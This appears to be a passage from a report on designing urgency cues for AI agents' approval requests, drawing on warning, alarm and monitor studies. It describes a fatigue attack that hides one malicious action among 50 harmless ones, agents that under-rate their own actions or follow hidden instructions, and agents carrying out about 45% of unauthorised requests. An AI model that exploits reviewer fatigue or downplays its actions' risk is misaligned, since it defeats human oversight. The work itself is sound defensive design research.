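The new, simpler text barely changed behaviour, but the new design almost doubled the share of people who stayed away. People did not understand the danger much better. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking e-mail, and offered two answers. The new text led 49% to choose correctly, compared with 38% for Chrome's old text, while guessing would have scored 50%.

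This is strong evidence that design can change decisions, but weaker evidence that urgency cues can. The new design made the safe choice more attractive by giving it a bright blue button, and made the unsafe choice more work by hiding the way to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". The yellow version, which should have seemed more urgent than the grey one, had less effect. Google had already decided to reserve red backgrounds for warnings about malicious software and fake websites, so that people would not confuse those more serious threats with a warning that was often false.

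Most Chrome users saw this warning no more than about once a month, and the improvement lasted for at least four months. A coding agent may ask for approval dozens of times in one session, so its users could get used to a new design much sooner. If most requests are harmless, pushing users towards refusal would also block useful work. An agent could reasonably do this at level 4, but at level 3 it would mostly obstruct work the user wants done.

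In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested colour on chatbot answers, which people see much more often. Their browser extension used a second AI model to check each answer for problems such as invented facts or flattery. A small marker under the answer was green if the model found no problem, yellow for a low risk and red for a high one. Forty-five people used the extension for two weeks, with the markers hidden in the first week and visible in the second.

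Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed much less. They questioned, corrected or checked 8.7% of the flagged answers in the week when the markers were hidden and 10.8% in the week when they were visible, a difference that was not statistically significant. The extension flagged 44% of answers in the second week, so anyone who reacted to every flag would have had to stop at almost every other answer. More than nine in ten of those flags were yellow.

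Some participants also found it easier to trust answers without a flag. They reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often in the second week, although they may have been asking the chatbot about different things. A calm-looking approval request could have the same effect, because people who learn that requests for dangerous actions are red have less reason to read a yellow one.

These participants could ignore the markers and carry on, but a person has to answer a level 3 or 4 request before the agent can act. An urgency cue might therefore affect approvals more than the markers affected these conversations. Still, the results are a good reason to measure what people do rather than ask them whether the colours made them more careful.

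### How often a red request would be right

Red would keep its meaning only if the agent used it accurately. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions, two of which are dangerous, meaning that the user would refuse them if they understood them. The system marks 90% of dangerous actions red, but also some harmless ones.

| | 2% of harmless actions marked red | 10% of harmless actions marked red |
|---|---|---|
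| Dangerous actions marked red | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Harmless actions marked red | 4.0 | 19.8 |
| All red requests | 5.8 | 21.6 |
| Share of red requests that are dangerous | 31% | 8% |

Catching more dangerous actions would hardly help the second system. If it caught all of them, the share of red requests that are dangerous would rise only from 8% to 9%. To raise that share to half, the system could mark no more than about 0.9% of harmless actions red.

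A real monitor, built by Hossain and colleagues, falls between the two columns. It detected 89% of 120 forbidden actions and raised false alerts on 4% of 120 harmless ones. At those rates, if two in 200 actions were dangerous, about 18% of red requests would be dangerous. The researchers tested the monitor on variations of 24 scripted attacks, so it might do worse in ordinary use.

Red requests can be worth reading even if most are harmless. When 8% are dangerous, checking them all is worthwhile if the harm from one dangerous action outweighs the effort of more than 12 checks. The harm from a deleted database almost certainly does. But people tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it is right, so someone who has approved 11 harmless red requests may not read the twelfth.

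The system also leaves one dangerous action in ten without a red mark, which is one in every 1,000 actions in this example. Even if users stopped none of these, they would need to refuse only slightly more than 15% of the dangerous red requests to match Anthropic's ordinary prompt, where 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. If they refused half of the dangerous red requests, they would stop 45% of all dangerous actions.

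### Asking rarely

Agents can also ask for approval so rarely that the request itself serves as an urgency cue. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, warns that sending every action to a person leads to approvals without real review. It recommends asking only when human judgement would change the outcome.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how extra requests might reduce safety. The imaginary reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, but becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests, called the capacity:

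reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests reviewed − capacity)

Reliability never falls below 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches that minimum after 65 requests. Turan applied this to 125 proposed actions, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. Of the dangerous actions, 57% got through when the reviewer saw every proposed action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the 64% that looked riskiest.

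An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In another simulation, a cautious system requested approval for 88% of routine actions, and an attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time. When the system requested approval for 26% of routine actions, the same attack never worked, though the attacker could still succeed by adding many more harmless actions.

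These results follow from the formula, which Turan assumed rather than measured. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so a real reviewer is far from perfect at the start. For the invented example, the model predicts that a reviewer who saw all 200 actions would catch about 38% of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who saw only the red requests would catch 90%, whether there were six or 22, because both numbers are within the capacity of 25. But the model leaves out the cry-wolf effect. In practice, people would probably learn to ignore red if 22 red requests included fewer than two real dangers.

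In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but they were no stricter. This gives little support to the idea that being asked is enough of a signal, though it was not a full test, because the system still asked about more than half of all actions. Setting the rules also took up much of the time gained from fewer requests, so there was no clear time saving overall.

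Industry has long experience of limiting urgent signals in control rooms. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) cites a recommendation by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, that about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The actual shares in the plants it gives figures for were 25%, 40% and 35%. Total alarms were also far above the recommended average of 144 a day. At those shares, operators at a power plant with 2,000 alarms a day would face 700 high-priority ones, compared with about seven under the recommendations.

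Priorities can drift upwards because nobody wants to be responsible for ranking a serious problem too low. An extreme example is the Pembroke refinery in Wales, which had an explosion in 1994. According to Process Engineering's *Managing alarms to eliminate overload*, 87% of the refinery's alarms were set to "high", and the control systems overloaded the operators with information before the explosion.

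The 5% target applies to the alarms that people receive, not to the list of possible alarms. *Get your priorities (distribution) straight*, from the industrial safety consultancy exida, explains that the two differ because some alarms sound much more often than others. An agent's designer should likewise count the requests that people see, because a single rule that marks a common command red could produce most of the red requests. If 60 of the 200 actions in the invented example led to a visible request, a 5% limit would allow three red ones. The system with 2% false flags would make about 10% of its requests red, and the one with 10% false flags would make 36% red, about the same as in the overloaded plants.

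A limit like this is useful as a warning to the designer, but it should not determine which requests turn red. If an agent proposes five destructive actions in a day, all five should be red. A designer who sees too many red requests should check whether the rules for marking them red are too broad, or block the agent from taking some actions at all.

Graded signals can improve a control room when workers help design them. For *The Design of an Auditory Alarm Concept*, Sirkka, Fagerlönn and colleagues worked with 24 operators at a Swedish paper mill, where one shift had turned off the alarm speakers and forgotten to tell the next. The team created sounds at four levels of urgency for one part of the mill, using up to three musical notes followed by the crack of a breaking twig. Operators found it significantly easier to tell how urgent the new alarms were, and rated the sounds more useful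 and pleasant. The team also moved the speakers and changed how often alarms repeated, and did not measure whether operators responded better.

### Who sets the level

An agent that rates its own actions may set the urgency level too low, even if it is not being deceptive. If it has misunderstood the task, or followed an instruction hidden in a document, it may treat a harmful action as a routine step. There is also evidence that agents do not reliably become more careful as the stakes rise. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), a test of 16 AI models, agents carried out one type of unauthorised request in about 46% of cases when the request was for a reversible change, and in 45% when it would move money or give away a password.

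Fixed rules are harder to manipulate with persuasive text. The same study assigns severity from a list of possible actions, so sending a password always gets the top tier, however the agent explains it. AWS recommends that fixed rules determine the final rating, because text written by an attacker could persuade an AI model to rate an action as low risk. An AI model may provide a second rating, but that rating has to be checked against the rules.

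Rules can account for the details of an action. ConLeash, for example, checks where data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action changes. In a benchmark of 984 recorded tasks, it let 98.3% of steps within the user's earlier permissions proceed without asking and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond them. In 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 steps that went beyond permissions. These figures don't measure whether the actions were harmful, and Li and colleagues, who developed ConLeash, also built the benchmark.

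A separate AI classifier can handle actions that no rule describes, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Yan built one that sorted agents' tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete something. When used with a rule that blocked one kind of action, it missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When Yan ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five tools got different labels from one run to another. It also read only a tool's general description, so it could not distinguish deleting a scratch file from deleting a year of accounts.

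A classifier works better when its input includes the user's instructions. When Hossain and colleagues stopped their monitor from comparing actions with those instructions, the share of multi-step violations it caught fell from 86% to 38%, and its false alerts tripled. Fixed rules can rate an action's reversibility and reach without the instructions, but likelihood depends on them.

This suggests using fixed rules to set the starting level of urgency, based on how reversible the action is and how far its effects extend. A separate classifier with access to the user's instructions could then raise that level but not lower it, and the agent could also raise it. The request's wording should come from a record of what the agent is about to do, as in Hossain and colleagues' system, because an agent that writes its own request could describe a deletion as "tidying up".

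If every part of the system can raise a level and none can lower it, red requests will tend to become more common, as they did at Pembroke. The designers would have to review the red requests regularly and change any rule that mostly flags harmless actions. That review should not rely only on what users approve, because a tired user approves dangerous actions too.

Even careful reviewers would disagree about some levels. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions three times, each time in the role of a different reviewer. The "pragmatic" one considered 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more, but a company and a hobbyist can reasonably want different levels for the same command. Users could adjust some levels, as long as requests for irreversible actions with a large reach stay red.

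### An experiment that varies only urgency

To find out whether urgency cues help, researchers would need to show people the same requests with the same wording and change only the cue. Three versions would be enough:

- Plain requests all look alike.
- Matched requests use the headings and colours of the four-level design.
- Shuffled requests use the same headings and colours equally often, but in random order.

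The shuffled version matters because any new colour might make people look more closely for a while. If matched requests worked no better than shuffled ones, the benefit would come from variety rather than from matching the colour to the hazard. Half of the people using each version would also see a statement of consequences, which would show whether the cue adds anything once people have the facts. All the requests would need the same single click, since typing a name might change decisions regardless of colour, but researchers could test typing separately.

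Before the main experiment, a different group should rate the perceived urgency of each design by magnitude estimation. If they do not find the red version clearly more urgent than the yellow one, the experiment cannot test urgency.

Participants would do their own work over about a week and see around 200 requests each. At random points, two requests would show a dangerous command in place of the real one, but approving it would do no harm. In the matched version, one of the two would be red and the other would look calm. About four harmless requests would also be red, so people would learn that red is often a false alarm. Comparing responses to the two dangerous requests would show whether the gain from red outweighs any false reassurance from the calm design.

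Suppose 14% of people refuse a dangerous action when the request is plain, and 25% refuse it when the request has the cue. Researchers would need about 200 people in each of the six groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The total of 1,200 is only slightly more than Anthropic tested. They should also record how many harmless actions people refuse, how long each decision takes and how many people switch the requests off. If a matched cue led people to refuse more dangerous commands in the first few days of the study but not in the last few, it would have the same weakness as the prompts it replaced.
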